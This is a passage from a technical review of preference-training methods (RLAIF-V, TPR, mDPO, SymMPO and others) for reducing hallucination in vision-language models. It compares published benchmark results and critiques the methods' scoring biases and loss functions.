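Yu and colleagues trained two models, each for four rounds of 4,000 prompts. LLaVA-NeXT-34B, a larger open model, labeled the responses of LLaVA-1.5-7B. They had OmniLMM-12B label its own responses to test whether the method works without a stronger model. The prompts included questions about general knowledge, landmarks, films and text in images, as well as requests for descriptions.

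| Measure | LLaVA-1.5-7B | RLAIF-V 7B | OmniLMM-12B | RLAIF-V 12B | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, responses with a hallucination | 54.5% | 10.5% | 19.4% | 4.5% | 13.6% |
| MHumanEval, responses with a hallucination | 67.1% | 44.5% | 52.7% | 35.6% | 45.9% |
| MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination | 63.5% | 32.3% | 36.5% | 32.3% | 28.1% |
| AMBER, yes/no accuracy | 73.5% | 76.8% | 86.5% | 88.0% | 83.4% |
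| RefoMB, win rate for trustworthiness | 36.9% | 47.2% | 44.7% | 58.1% | 50.0% |
| RefoMB, overall win rate | 16.2% | 22.5% | 18.5% | 28.3% | 50.0% |

Both models' hallucination rates fell by more than three quarters on Object HalBench, but only by about a third on MHumanEval, where people check every kind of statement. More than a third of RLAIF-V 12B's responses there still contained an error, so most of its remaining errors probably didn't involve the common objects that Object HalBench checks.

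RLAIF-V 7B hallucinated less than its own labeler, which had hallucination rates of 12.6% on Object HalBench and 53.4% on MHumanEval. This is possible because the labeler only has to judge one claim at a time, which is easier than writing a whole description without errors. Another reason may be that RLAIF-V names fewer kinds of objects than the original LLaVA-1.5, as Lee found.

The paper's title claims "Super GPT-4V Trustworthiness". RLAIF-V 12B did have lower hallucination rates than GPT-4V on Object HalBench and MHumanEval, but not on MMHal-Bench. RefoMB, a benchmark from the same paper, adds a measure of overall quality. GPT-4 compares a model's response with GPT-4V's, using human-checked image descriptions that average 706 words. RLAIF-V 12B won 58.1% of these comparisons for trustworthiness, which means making fewer errors, but only 28.3% for overall quality.

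Published Object HalBench rates for RLAIF-V 7B also vary: 10.5% in the original paper, 8.5% in He, Chen and colleagues (2024), *Systematic Reward Gap Optimization for Mitigating VLM Hallucinations*, and 16.0% in the OPA-DPO paper. A difference of a few points between methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better when the results come from different papers.

### What splitting responses contributes

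Yu and colleagues tested whether splitting helps by asking an open model for one overall score instead. They also trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same amount of VLFeedback data. The second column shows how often people agreed that the preferred response was at least as good as the rejected one.

| Source of the labels | Agreement with people | Object HalBench, responses with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
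| No training | – | 54.5% |
| Overall score from an open model | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4V ratings in VLFeedback | 92.3% | 37.9% |
| Claim by claim, OmniLMM-12B | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| Claim by claim, LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 96.7% | 20.6% |

Training on the overall scores had almost no effect. When responses were split into claims, even the smaller labeler produced useful pairs, and the larger one did better. The agreement figures are less precise than they look, because ties count as agreement and the three figures for open models, all exact multiples of one thirtieth, may come from as few as 30 pairs. The comparison with VLFeedback tests more than the labels, because different models wrote the responses in that dataset.

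He et al. found a similar benefit from splitting responses before ranking them. With 8,000 preference pairs, this method brought LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on Object HalBench to 9.7%, compared with 25.5% for ranking whole responses.

Another test compared sources of preferred responses. Training LLaVA-1.5-7B on the human corrections in the RLHF-V dataset gave a hallucination rate of 28.5% on Object HalBench. When RLAIF-V generated new pairs for the same prompts, the rate was 10.1%. Replacing only the preferred responses in those pairs with the human-written corrections raised it to 25.7%. This agrees with the evidence that models learn better from preferred responses they wrote themselves. The mismatch between the RLHF-V responses and the model's own was large here because none of the responses in the released data came from LLaVA-1.5-7B. Muffin and the original LLaVA wrote about two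 thirds of them.

### Using the data on other models

RLAIF-V's preference data also helped models that did not generate it, although on-policy data should work best for the model that did. Yu and colleagues used the pairs from OmniLMM's first round to train MiniCPM-V, MiniCPM-V 2 and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5. Hallucination fell in all four models on both Object HalBench and AMBER, in some cases by more than in OmniLMM. Which model wrote the responses may therefore matter less than how closely their style and errors resemble those of the model being trained. The pairs also keep one advantage of on-policy data when used to train another model, because both responses in a pair come from the same model and differ little in style.

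OPA-DPO, RPO and UE-DPO reused some of the RLAIF-V data. Adding pairs from HA-DPO or human corrections from RLHF-V to the RLAIF-V data further lowered the hallucination rate on Object HalBench. That benchmark checks only common objects, so the result doesn't show whether combining the data also reduced other kinds of errors.

### Choosing among responses after training

RLAIF-V also uses the implicit reward from DPO to choose among several responses when someone asks the trained model a question. It averages this reward over the $T$ tokens of each response:

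$$r(y) = \frac{\beta}{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Without division by $T$, the reward tends to favor short responses, because DPO often makes both responses in a pair less likely, and the logarithm then tends to be negative and to grow more negative with length. Suppose a 40-token response has a log-ratio of −2 and an 80-token response has one of −3. The shorter response scores higher before the division, but the longer one scores higher after it, because −3/80 is closer to zero than −2/40. When Yu and colleagues picked the best of 64 responses from LLaVA-1.5-7B, the responses picked using the undivided reward were 7.7 words shorter than average, while those picked using the divided reward were 3.9 words longer.

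For RLAIF-V 7B, choosing the best of 32 responses lowered the Object HalBench rate from 10.5% to 6.8% and the MHumanEval rate from 44.5% to 39.7%. For the 12-billion-parameter model, choosing the best of 16 left the Object HalBench rate at 4.5% but lowered the MHumanEval rate from 35.6% to 29.5%. The 12-billion-parameter model's reward also improved responses from Qwen-VL-Chat, a model not trained with RLAIF-V. The drawback is that the model has to write 16 or 32 responses for each one the user sees.

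### Checking with CLIP

CSR (calibrated self-rewarding), a method from Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, scores sentences instead of claims and asks no questions. The score of a sentence $s$ with tokens $s_1, s_2, \dots$ is

$$R(s) = \lambda \max\big(100 \cos(v, s),\, 0\big) + (1-\lambda) \prod_t P(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})$$

The first part measures how similar CLIP's representations of the image $v$ and the sentence are, and the second is the probability that the model itself assigns to the sentence. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The model writes several versions of each sentence and continues from those with the highest and lowest scores. The finished responses with the highest and lowest total scores form the preference pair.

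After three rounds on about 13,000 prompts, LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIRs fell from 48.8% to 21.0%, and the 13-billion-parameter model's fell from 48.3% to 28.0%. CLIP's contribution is less clear, because the rates still fell to 24.0% and 37.0% when the models graded their own responses without it. The success of this simpler method is hard to reconcile with the RLAIF-V test, in which overall scores barely helped. The two tests used different graders and benchmarks, so either could be unrepresentative.

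The two parts of the formula also have very different scales. A similarity of 0.3 counts as 30, whereas a 12-token sentence with a probability of 80% per token counts as 0.07, so the CLIP term determines almost every comparison unless $\lambda$ is very small. Sentence scores are also never negative, so adding them up, as the published formula does, favours responses with more sentences, the opposite of RLAIF-V's bias. For example, four sentences with 29 points each score higher than three with 31 points each (116 against 93).

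CLIP can also miss small errors. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) compared 22,000 captions with altered versions and found that the median similarity to the image fell only from 0.303 to 0.294. The drop was small partly because CLIP reads at most 77 tokens, and in 43% of the pairs the alteration came after that point. CSR avoids this limit by scoring one sentence at a time, which may help CLIP detect errors somewhat better. But if only the color is wrong in "A blue bicycle stands against a brick wall", the rest of the sentence still matches the image, and the similarity may not fall much.

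### Checking objects

CHAIR-DPO, from *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), compares responses by CHAIRi. It drops pairs whose scores are too close, since their labels would be random. It can also repeat the process with new responses from the trained model.

CHAIRi is simple and easy to interpret, but when a model is trained on a benchmark's metric, a better score on that benchmark is weaker evidence of improvement. CHAIRi also doesn't measure false colours, positions or numbers, so these errors don't affect the pairs. If two descriptions contain the same invented dog, the one that mentions the bicycle more often becomes the preferred response, whereas RLAIF-V gives no reward for repeating a true claim.

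SENTINEL uses object detectors to check each sentence of a description as the model writes it. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) motivates this by showing that hallucinations become more common as descriptions get longer, and that stopping them early limits their spread. If the model writes "A man waits beside the bicycle" when there is no man in the image, it may go on to describe his coat and his bag. A whole-response score would count all three errors, whereas a preference pair built at the first false sentence targets the man. Without him, the model would have no reason to mention the coat or the bag. However, the detectors check only objects and may miss small or unusual ones.

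### Rebuilding responses topic by topic

Ranking can only select from responses a model has already written, and each may contain errors. Topic-level preference rewriting (TPR, also known as TPO), developed by He and colleagues, creates a new pair from several responses by combining their best parts into the preferred response and their worst parts into the rejected one.

The model writes ten responses, splits them into claims and groups claims about the same topic, such as a bicycle's colour. It then turns each claim into an open question, such as "What colour is the bicycle?", and answers it to get another version of the claim. LLaVA-NeXT-34B scores every version by the probability it assigns to "yes" minus the probability it assigns to "no". Finally, the model rewrites one of its responses twice, once with the highest-scoring versions and once with lower-scoring ones.

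This gives control over the difference in score between the two responses, which He and colleagues call the reward gap. Suppose "The bicycle is red" scores 0.9, "The bicycle is orange" scores 0.1 and "The bicycle is blue" scores −0.8. Pairing red with blue gives a gap of 1.7, and pairing red with orange gives a gap of 0.8. The basic method always uses the largest gap. A second version does this for the first 60% of the data, then chooses higher-scoring false claims so that the model has to learn finer distinctions.

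With 20,000 pairs, the basic method lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 53.6% to 4.0%, and the second version lowered it to 3.4%. The benchmark has 300 images, so the two results differ by about two responses. The share of MMHal-Bench answers containing a hallucination fell from 51.0% to 31.2% with the basic method and 30.2% with the second version, both slightly above the 29.2% that He and colleagues list for RLAIF-V.

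The results depended heavily on how the method rewrote responses. In tests with 8,000 pairs, the hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 5.9% with the full method, 29.7% when it chose replacements at random, and 35.5% when it inserted them without smoothing the text. Both weaker versions did worse than ranking the original responses by their claims.

TPR works most naturally for attributes such as colour, which every bicycle has. Invented objects are harder to correct, because the open question may assume that they exist. For "A man waits beside the bicycle", the question might be "Who is waiting beside the bicycle?" Khayatan and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 rarely rejects such assumptions, so its new answers might be "a woman" or "a cyclist" even when nobody is there.

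In two published examples, TPR's preferred response deletes content instead of correcting it. One original response mentions two people and a bowl at a table with pizzas, and the preferred version leaves out the people and the bowl. The other preferred version drops the umbrellas from a street scene. If many pairs look like this, the training also teaches the model to write less. He and colleagues use only the yes/no part of AMBER, so their results don't show whether coverage fell.

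### When the checker makes the same mistakes

A labeler can help correct an error only if it rejects the false claim. If the labeler also answers that a man is waiting beside the bicycle, the false sentence does not count against the response. Repeating the process doesn't help, because the same labeler accepts the same error every time. The risk is greatest when a model labels its own responses.

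Self-labeling can still work because a model may answer a direct question correctly even when its description is wrong, as Qwen2-VL-7B often did in the HII-DPO study. Claim-by-claim checking can use the correct answer to improve the description. It can't supply knowledge that the model lacks both when describing the image and when answering direct questions.

He and colleagues tested this limit by having LLaVA-1.5-7B replace the larger labeler in TPR.

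| Measure | No training | LLaVA-NeXT-34B as labeler | LLaVA-1.5-7B labels itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, responses with a hallucination | 53.6% | 4.0% | 5.8% |
| AMBER, yes/no accuracy | 73.5% | 82.3% | 81.7% |
| MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination | 51.0% | 31.2% | 44.8% |

The smaller labeler did almost as well as the larger one on common objects. On the harder questions in MMHal-Bench, it removed 6 of 49 hallucinated answers, while the larger one removed 19. Similarly, when OmniLMM labeled its own responses, its hallucination rate fell by 77% on Object HalBench but by only 12% on MMHal-Bench, or four fewer hallucinated answers out of 96.

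The labeler's bias towards yes or no also matters. LLaVA-1.5 answers yes too often, so as a labeler it would accept many false claims. A labeler that leans towards no would reject more true details and make detailed responses look worse. TPR is less sensitive to this bias than RLAIF-V because it compares several versions of the same claim. If the bias raises the scores of all versions equally, their order stays the same.

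### Errors in splitting

The language model that splits responses into claims can't see the image, and its mistakes affect the score before the labeler gets any questions. If it leaves out a false claim, the hallucination goes unchecked. If it treats "The street looks deserted" as an opinion, a true and useful observation is left out of the score.

One hallucination can also become several claims. "A tall man in a black coat waits beside the bicycle" might be split into four: there is a man, he is tall, he wears a black coat, and he is beside the bicycle. The labeler could reject all four, while a shorter hallucination such as "There is a dog" would count as one error. Splitting can therefore change which response is preferred even if the labeler makes no mistakes.

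Negative claims are hard to check with yes-or-no questions. The RLAIF-V instructions tell the language model to keep words such as "not" when it turns a claim into a question, so "There are no people in the street" becomes "Are there no people in the street?" This preserves the meaning, but if the street is empty, both "yes" and "no" are natural answers, and the score treats "no" as a rejection. Wrongly rejecting these claims would discourage true statements about what is absent from an image.

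People agreed with 96.7% of the preference pairs in one RLAIF-V test, so errors in splitting responses into claims probably rarely reverse a preference. Mistakes did more harm in TPR, which also has to group claims by topic. Grouping them by text alone, without checking that they refer to the same part of the image, raised the hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 5.9% to 13.4%.

### Why counting errors rewards fewer claims

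RLAIF-V's score subtracts a point for each claim the labeler rejects, including true claims rejected by mistake, and adds nothing for claims it accepts. Adding a claim can therefore never raise the score, so the safest response is one with no claims the labeler can check.

Choosing the response with fewer rejected claims favours shorter lists of claims, even when they are no more accurate. Suppose one response has 12 claims and another has 6, and each claim independently has a 10% chance of rejection. The response with 6 claims will have fewer rejections 51% of the time and more 18% of the time. The method drops ties, so the shorter response will be the preferred one in 74% of the remaining pairs.

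Yu and colleagues also tried scoring responses by the share of rejected claims. A response with 2 rejections among 12 claims would then rank above one with 1 rejection among 4, whereas counting rejections gives the opposite order.

| Score | Agreement with people | Object HalBench | MHumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rejected claims | 96.7% | 13.3% | 41.8% |
| Share of rejected claims | 83.3% | 27.1% | 53.4% |

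Counting did much better on every measure in the table. However, the two benchmark columns give the share of responses with at least one hallucination, which tends to fall when a model makes fewer claims. Part of the advantage could therefore come from the bias, and the comparison includes no measure of coverage to check this.

The share of false claims also has a weakness, because a model can lower it by adding safe claims. If a description invents a man, adding "the wall has bricks" and "the bicycle has wheels" would lower the share without telling the reader anything useful. Neither score distinguishes these obvious details from the lamp post, which a reader would not otherwise know about.

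## Preference training that ignores the image

An accurate checker makes it more likely that the preferred response is the faithful one, but the model may still learn to prefer it without using the image. If the wording alone shows which response is preferred, the model can lower the DPO loss using only the text.

### How wording gives the answer away

Suppose a preference pair contains these two descriptions of the street with the red bicycle:

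- **Preferred:** "The picture shows a red bicycle. No people are visible."
- **Rejected:** "A red bicycle stands against a wall, and a man is probably waiting for a friend nearby."

Someone who had never seen the photograph could guess which response was rejected, because it speculates. If many pairs differ in this way, the model can learn to avoid speculation without learning to check the photograph for people.

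The DPO loss permits this. Let $m$ stand for the image and $q$ for the prompt, and suppose that training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that depends only on its text:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid m,q) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid m,q)\, e^{g(q,y)}}{N(m,q)}$$

The constant $N(m,q)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. It is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the DPO margin. The margin becomes $\beta\,[g(q,y_w) - g(q,y_l)]$, which doesn't depend on the image.

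Such a policy's outputs still depend on the image, because it starts from the reference model's image-dependent probabilities. But it applies what it learned from the preference pairs in the same way to every photograph, including photographs of streets where a man really is waiting.

### Training with the images removed

In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested how much the images contribute to preference training. They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small vision-language model, on 10,000 preference pairs from the Silkie dataset, in which GPT-4V had rated the responses. They then repeated the training with every image removed. On MMHal-Bench, the model trained without images scored about as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better.

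For this model and dataset, the images added nothing measurable to the effect of DPO. The Silkie pairs may be especially easy to learn from text, because different models often wrote the two responses and GPT-4V's ratings also rewarded helpfulness. Pairs in which an annotator changed "left" to "right" contain far fewer textual clues about which response is preferred. Wang and colleagues report the no-image test only for the Silkie pairs, so it is unclear how far the result extends to human corrections or to a model's own responses.

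Ordinary DPO also improved Bunny only slightly. Its MMHal-Bench score rose from 2.11 to 2.28, and the share of answers with a hallucination fell from 58% to 56%, or about two of 96 answers. If training with images and training without them both have little effect, their scores will be similar whatever the reason. The experiment also doesn't show that the trained model ignores images when it answers questions, since only the training data lacked them.

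### The three losses in mDPO

The method that Wang and colleagues propose, mDPO, adds a comparison between images. It keeps the preferred response fixed and pairs it with the original photograph $m_w$ and a damaged copy $m_l$, usually a random crop of less than 20% of the photograph. If $\hat r(m,q,y)$ stands for the implicit reward, the full loss is

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{mDPO}} = &-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(m_w,q,y_w) - \hat r(m_w,q,y_l)\big) \\ &-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(m_w,q,y_w) - \hat r(m_l,q,y_w)\big) \\ &-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(m_w,q,y_w) - \delta\big)\end{aligned}$$

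The top line is the ordinary DPO loss. The middle line is the image loss, which falls when training raises the preferred response's probability more for the full photograph than for the crop. The bottom line anchors the preferred response's probability, as in OPA-DPO, and the constant $\delta$ is normally zero.

The table shows how the losses respond to different changes in the policy, with made-up log-probabilities and $\beta = 0.1$.

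| Policy | Preferred, full photo | Rejected, full photo | Preferred, cropped photo | DPO loss | Image loss | Anchor loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −14 | −11 | −18 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Learns from wording only | −12 | −14 | −16 | 0.474 | 0.693 | 0.598 |
| Relies more on the photo | −12 | −14 | −21 | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.598 |
| Makes both responses less likely | −15 | −17 | −19 | 0.474 | 0.693 | 0.744 |

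All three trained policies have the same DPO loss. Only the policy that relies more on the photograph lowers the image loss. The anchor penalizes the policy that makes the true description less likely.

The image loss may also allow a shortcut. A small crop, enlarged to the normal input size, probably looks different from an ordinary photograph. The policy could learn to recognise crops and make every detailed response to them less likely, without checking whether the bicycle is there.

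### What mDPO achieved

Wang and colleagues trained two models on the same 10,000 pairs with DPO and with mDPO.

| Measure | Bunny-3B | DPO | mDPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | DPO | mDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination | 58% | 56% | 42% | 57% | 65% | 54% |
| Object HalBench, responses with a hallucination | 43.0% | 44.3% | 27.0% | 54.7% | 49.0% | 35.7% |
| AMBER Hal | 64.9 | 58.9 | 37.7 | 34.7 | 34.5 | 24.5 |
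| AMBER Cover | 75.6 | 74.1 | 67.4 | 51.8 | 55.1 | 52.4 |

LLaVA's Hal score fell by 10 points while its coverage stayed slightly above the original level, so naming fewer objects doesn't explain that improvement. Bunny lost 8 points of coverage, which Wang and colleagues describe as minor given the drop in hallucination. They also found that mDPO improved with more training pairs while DPO did not.

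With Bunny, about half of mDPO's gain over DPO on MMHal-Bench came from the 12 questions that assume something false about the image. The average rating on these questions rose from 1.50 out of 6 with DPO to 4.17 with mDPO. The model may have compared the question with the image, as Wang and colleagues conclude, or it may have become more willing to reject any assumption. Khayatan and colleagues also asked questions with true assumptions, and found that their own training had both effects.

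Removing parts of mDPO shows that the image comparison matters more than the anchor. The table gives results for Bunny.

| Version | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination | Object HalBench, responses with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mDPO | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |
| No image comparison | 2.36 | 53% | 40.3% |
| No anchor | 2.50 | 48% | 34.3% |
| Neither (ordinary DPO) | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
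| Random photo instead of a crop | 2.81 | 46% | 40.7% |
| Crop of 20–50% | 2.92 | 42% | 33.7% |

When the rejected image was a random photograph, the hallucination rate on Object HalBench was no better than with no image comparison. A random photograph, such as a kitchen when the original shows a street, is probably too easy to tell apart to teach the model much about details. Yet the same version did much better on MMHal-Bench, so even an easy comparison can change how a model answers questions.

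### The term that doesn't cancel

The partition function $Z$ cancels in ordinary DPO, but the image loss in mDPO compares one response under two images, which have different partition functions. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, point out that mDPO and similar methods drop them without justification. The full difference in reward is

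$$r(m_w,q,y_w) - r(m_l,q,y_w) = u + c$$

$$u = \hat r(m_w,q,y_w) - \hat r(m_l,q,y_w), \qquad c = \beta\,\big[\log Z(m_w,q) - \log Z(m_l,q)\big]$$

The image loss uses $u$ alone. Liu and colleagues show that including $c$ changes the weight of each gradient update from $\sigma(-u)$ to $\sigma(-(u+c))$ but not its direction, because $c$ doesn't depend on the policy's parameters. They argue that without $c$, some image pairs get too much weight and others too little.

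A simplified case shows the rough size of the error. Suppose every response is either faithful or hallucinated, and faithful responses have the higher reward. Suppose also that the reference model responds faithfully 80% of the time to the full photograph and 20% of the time to the crop. The ratio of the two partition functions then stays below 0.8/0.2, or 4, however much the rewards differ. With $\beta = 0.1$, $c$ is therefore less than $0.1 \times \ln 4$, or 0.14, and the correct initial weight is between 0.47 and 0.50, while mDPO uses 0.50. Even if the model responded faithfully to only 1% of crops, the correct weight would be at least 0.39. The error could be larger with a higher $\beta$, or if even the best response to the damaged image had a low reward.

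The objection also depends on how the reward is defined. Comparisons between responses to the same image can't determine how rewards compare across images. Subtracting $\beta \log Z(m,q)$ from every reward changes neither the preferences between those responses nor the optimal policy, but it makes every partition function equal to 1. On that scale, $c$ is zero and the image loss is exact. Human comparisons of the two images might follow a different scale, but mDPO uses none and assumes that the original photograph is preferred.

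### A symmetric comparison

SymMPO, the method from Liu and colleagues, avoids the problem by comparing two responses under each image. For every photograph $m$, it finds a similar photograph $m'$ with CLIP. Each photograph has its own preferred response to the same prompt, $y$ and $y'$, and that response serves as the rejected one for the other photograph:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(m,q,y) - \hat r(m,q,y')\big) - \log \sigma\big(\hat r(m',q,y') - \hat r(m',q,y)\big)$$

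Both partition functions cancel because each comparison keeps the image fixed. A policy also cannot reduce this loss by learning from text alone. Suppose $y$ describes a photograph of an empty street and $y'$ describes a photograph of a similar street with a man in it. A policy that favours $y$ by a margin of 0.5 for both photographs has a loss of 0.474 on the first and 0.974 on the second. The total is 1.448, up from 1.386 at the start of training. Any preference based only on wording lowers the loss on one photograph and raises it by at least as much on the other, so the total can never fall below its starting value.

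This protection covers only part of the training, because SymMPO also includes ordinary DPO and anchors for both preferred responses. Another loss keeps the margins for the two photographs similar. The photographs may also be easier to tell apart than intended. In one published pair, both show forests, but one has green trees and layered rock, while the other has fallen autumn leaves and a rotting log. A model can match each description to its photograph without noticing fine detail.

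For a direct comparison, Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with three methods on the same 21,400 image–prompt pairs.

| Training | Object HalBench, responses with a hallucination | MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination | AMBER, yes/no accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5% | 56.2% | 71.8% |
| DPO | 12.9% | 49.0% | 71.3% |
| mDPO | 19.9% | 50.0% | 80.6% |
| SymMPO | 19.5% | 42.7% | 82.6% |

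Most of the improvement on AMBER came with mDPO, even though its loss omits the partition functions. SymMPO added 2 points, and some of that may come from its extra responses and losses rather than the corrected theory. The larger difference on MMHal-Bench is seven of 96 answers. No experiment in the paper changes only the partition functions, but these results and the estimate above suggest that omitting them matters much less than whether the training compares images at all.

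Ordinary DPO did best on Object HalBench, and the 13-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Liu and colleagues say this is because the automatic captions used to build their preference pairs miss fine visual details. But DPO used the same captions, so this doesn't explain why it did better than the other two methods. DPO may have made descriptions less detailed, which would lower the hallucination rate, but the paper doesn't report coverage.

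### Other places to bring in the image

V-DPO and CHiP make the same kind of comparison as mDPO but damage the image differently. According to Liu and colleagues, whose objection covers both methods, V-DPO uses a generative model to replace key objects and CHiP adds noise. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MISP-DPO, which uses three rejected images at once. *P2-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses altered images both to produce the responses and to compare them. *Context Blindness in DPO* (Ko, Park and colleagues, 2026) introduces C²-DPO, which compares preferences with and without a caption.

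| Method | What the added comparison keeps fixed | What it changes | Do the partition functions cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| mDPO | Preferred response | Photo or crop | No |
| V-DPO | Preferred response | Photo or copy with objects replaced | No |
| CHiP | Preferred response | Photo or noisy copy | No |
| MISP-DPO | Preferred response | Photo or three other photos | No |
| SymMPO | Each of two photos | Response | Yes |
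| P²-DPO, calibration loss | Preferred response | Photo with an enlarged detail or with that detail erased | No |
| C²-DPO | Photo and both responses | With or without a caption | Yes |

#### Several rejected images

A model could learn to reject one damaged image by a single feature, such as its colour. MISP-DPO therefore chooses three photographs that differ from the original in different ways. It represents the differences with CLIP and a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each one with a few active features. It favours photographs whose differences are large or hard for the autoencoder to reconstruct, and avoids choosing three with similar features.

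The loss uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options:

$$P(m_w \text{ ranks first}) = \frac{e^{\hat r(m_w,q,y_w)}}{e^{\hat r(m_w,q,y_w)} + \sum_{i=1}^{3} e^{\hat r(m_i,q,y_w)}}$$

At the start of training, all four implicit rewards are zero, so the original photograph has a 25% chance of ranking first. As training continues, the rejected photographs that still have high implicit rewards get most of the weight. If one of them has an implicit reward 2 points higher than the other two, it gets 79% of the weight and the others get 11% each.

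Li and colleagues trained three models on the RLHF-V pairs. The table gives the share of MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination.

| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 22.3% | 18.1% |
| DPO | 37.5% | 18.8% | 11.5% |
| mDPO | 49.8% | 21.3% | 14.9% |
| CHiP | 34.0% | 16.0% | 13.8% |
| Three random photos | 36.5% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| MISP-DPO | 32.3% | 13.5% | 11.5% |

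Ordinary DPO did better than mDPO on all three models here, the opposite of what Wang and colleagues found. It also did better than CHiP on average across five benchmarks. One reason may be that the preferences in the RLHF-V corrections are harder to learn from wording alone than those in the Silkie pairs, which would leave less for an image comparison to fix.

But the comparison may be unfair to mDPO. Li and colleagues say their version of mDPO used a diffusion-generated image, while the original used a crop. They also ran it with $\beta = 0.1$ and their own method, MISP-DPO, with $\beta = 0.5$, and MISP-DPO did worse at 0.1 in their tests. The table does show that a well-tuned DPO baseline can be hard to beat, since on the largest model even MISP-DPO only matched it, but it doesn't show that image comparisons are useless.

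#### Using altered images to write the responses

P²-DPO starts from cases where the model attends to the right part of the image but still answers incorrectly. It finds the region that receives the most attention and makes two versions of the input, one with an enlarged crop of that region added and one with the region partly erased. The model's answer to the first becomes the preferred response, and its answer to the second becomes the rejected one. DPO then trains on both responses with the original image. A second set of pairs combines the model's answers to clear and noisy images, and trains it to give the clear-image answer when it receives the noisy image.

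These pairs reflect differences in what the model could see, but wording can still reveal the label if answers to erased images tend to be vaguer. P²-DPO therefore adds a calibration loss. If $m_+$ is the photograph with the enlarged detail and $m_-$ the one with the detail erased, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cal}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_+,q)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_-,q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid m_+,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid m_-,q)}\right)$$

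Only the first ratio contains the model being trained. The loss therefore makes the preferred response depend more on the detail, and the rejected response affects only the weight of the update.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, P²-DPO lowered the AMBER Hal score from 36.4 to 26.7. The score was 34.5 with DPO and 27.3 with V-DPO, both trained on the human corrections in RLHF-V. A later table in the P²-DPO paper lists 29.3 for P²-DPO, which would put it behind V-DPO. In that table, the score without the calibration loss is 33.1, so the image comparison seems to account for a good part of the improvement.

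Zhang and colleagues also measured whether the model attended to the right place in questions about text in images, by dividing the average attention inside the box containing the answer by the average outside it. This ratio rose from 14.7 to 15.6 with DPO and to 18.7 with P²-DPO. Among questions where the ratio was above 14, accuracy was 66.3% for the original model, 65.7% with DPO and 70.1% with P²-DPO. DPO therefore directed slightly more attention to the answer without making the model better at reading it.

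Another test added noise to the POPE images. At a moderate noise level, P²-DPO's F1 score was more than 4 points higher than the original model's. This robustness is useful, but it is ambiguous evidence that the model uses the image, because noise wouldn't affect a model that ignored the image.

#### Comparing preferences with and without context

Ko and colleagues measure how much extra context strengthens a model's preference for the faithful response. Their measure, contextual preference gain (CPG), is the DPO margin with the full input $x$ minus the margin with a reduced input $x'$:

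$$\mathrm{CPG} = \big[\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big] - \big[\hat r(x',y_w) - \hat r(x',y_l)\big]$$

If the margin is 0.5 with the context and 0.1 without it, the gain is 0.4. If the margin is 0.5 in both cases, the gain is zero. Each bracket compares two responses to the same input, so the partition functions cancel. Subtracting one margin from the other also cancels any preference based only on wording.

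In their main experiments, the context is an accurate caption added to the prompt, and the image is present in both inputs. Models with higher CPG hallucinated less. Three existing methods, including DPO, had values close to zero, which Ko and colleagues call context blindness. That term is too strong. The implicit reward measures change from the reference model, so a value of zero means that training didn't make the preference depend more on the caption, but the reference model may already have used the caption well. The finding is also about captions, so it isn't evidence that DPO ignores images.

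C²-DPO adds two losses to ordinary DPO on the full input. One increases CPG, and the other applies DPO to the input without the caption, so that the model can't raise CPG by getting worse when the caption is missing. On Object HalBench, the share of Qwen2-VL-2B's responses with a hallucination fell from 2.5% to 1.6%. The paper describes this as a 36% reduction, but on 300 images the difference is about three responses. Either loss alone raised the share above the 2.5% baseline.

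An appendix reports tests of the method that removed the image or added noise to it, instead of removing the caption. The Object HalBench rate was again 1.6% or 1.7%, but the AMBER Hal score was about 18, compared with 16.1 when the caption was removed and slightly worse than the baseline's 17.5. The accurate caption stayed in the prompt when the image was missing, so the model could still use it to recognise the faithful response. The results therefore may not mean that rewarding image use does little good.

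### How to check that a model uses the image

Repeating the training without images is a good check on a preference dataset. If the model improves just as much, the images didn't contribute to what it learned. This check would be most informative for datasets that reduce hallucination substantially, because the improvement is large enough to separate the text's contribution from the images'.

Removing the image at test time can test whether a model relies on it, since a model that does should perform much worse without it. To show that preference training increased this reliance, the drop must be larger after training than before, because the original model also used the image to some extent. A missing or black image is also an unusual input, and a good model might respond that it can't see anything.

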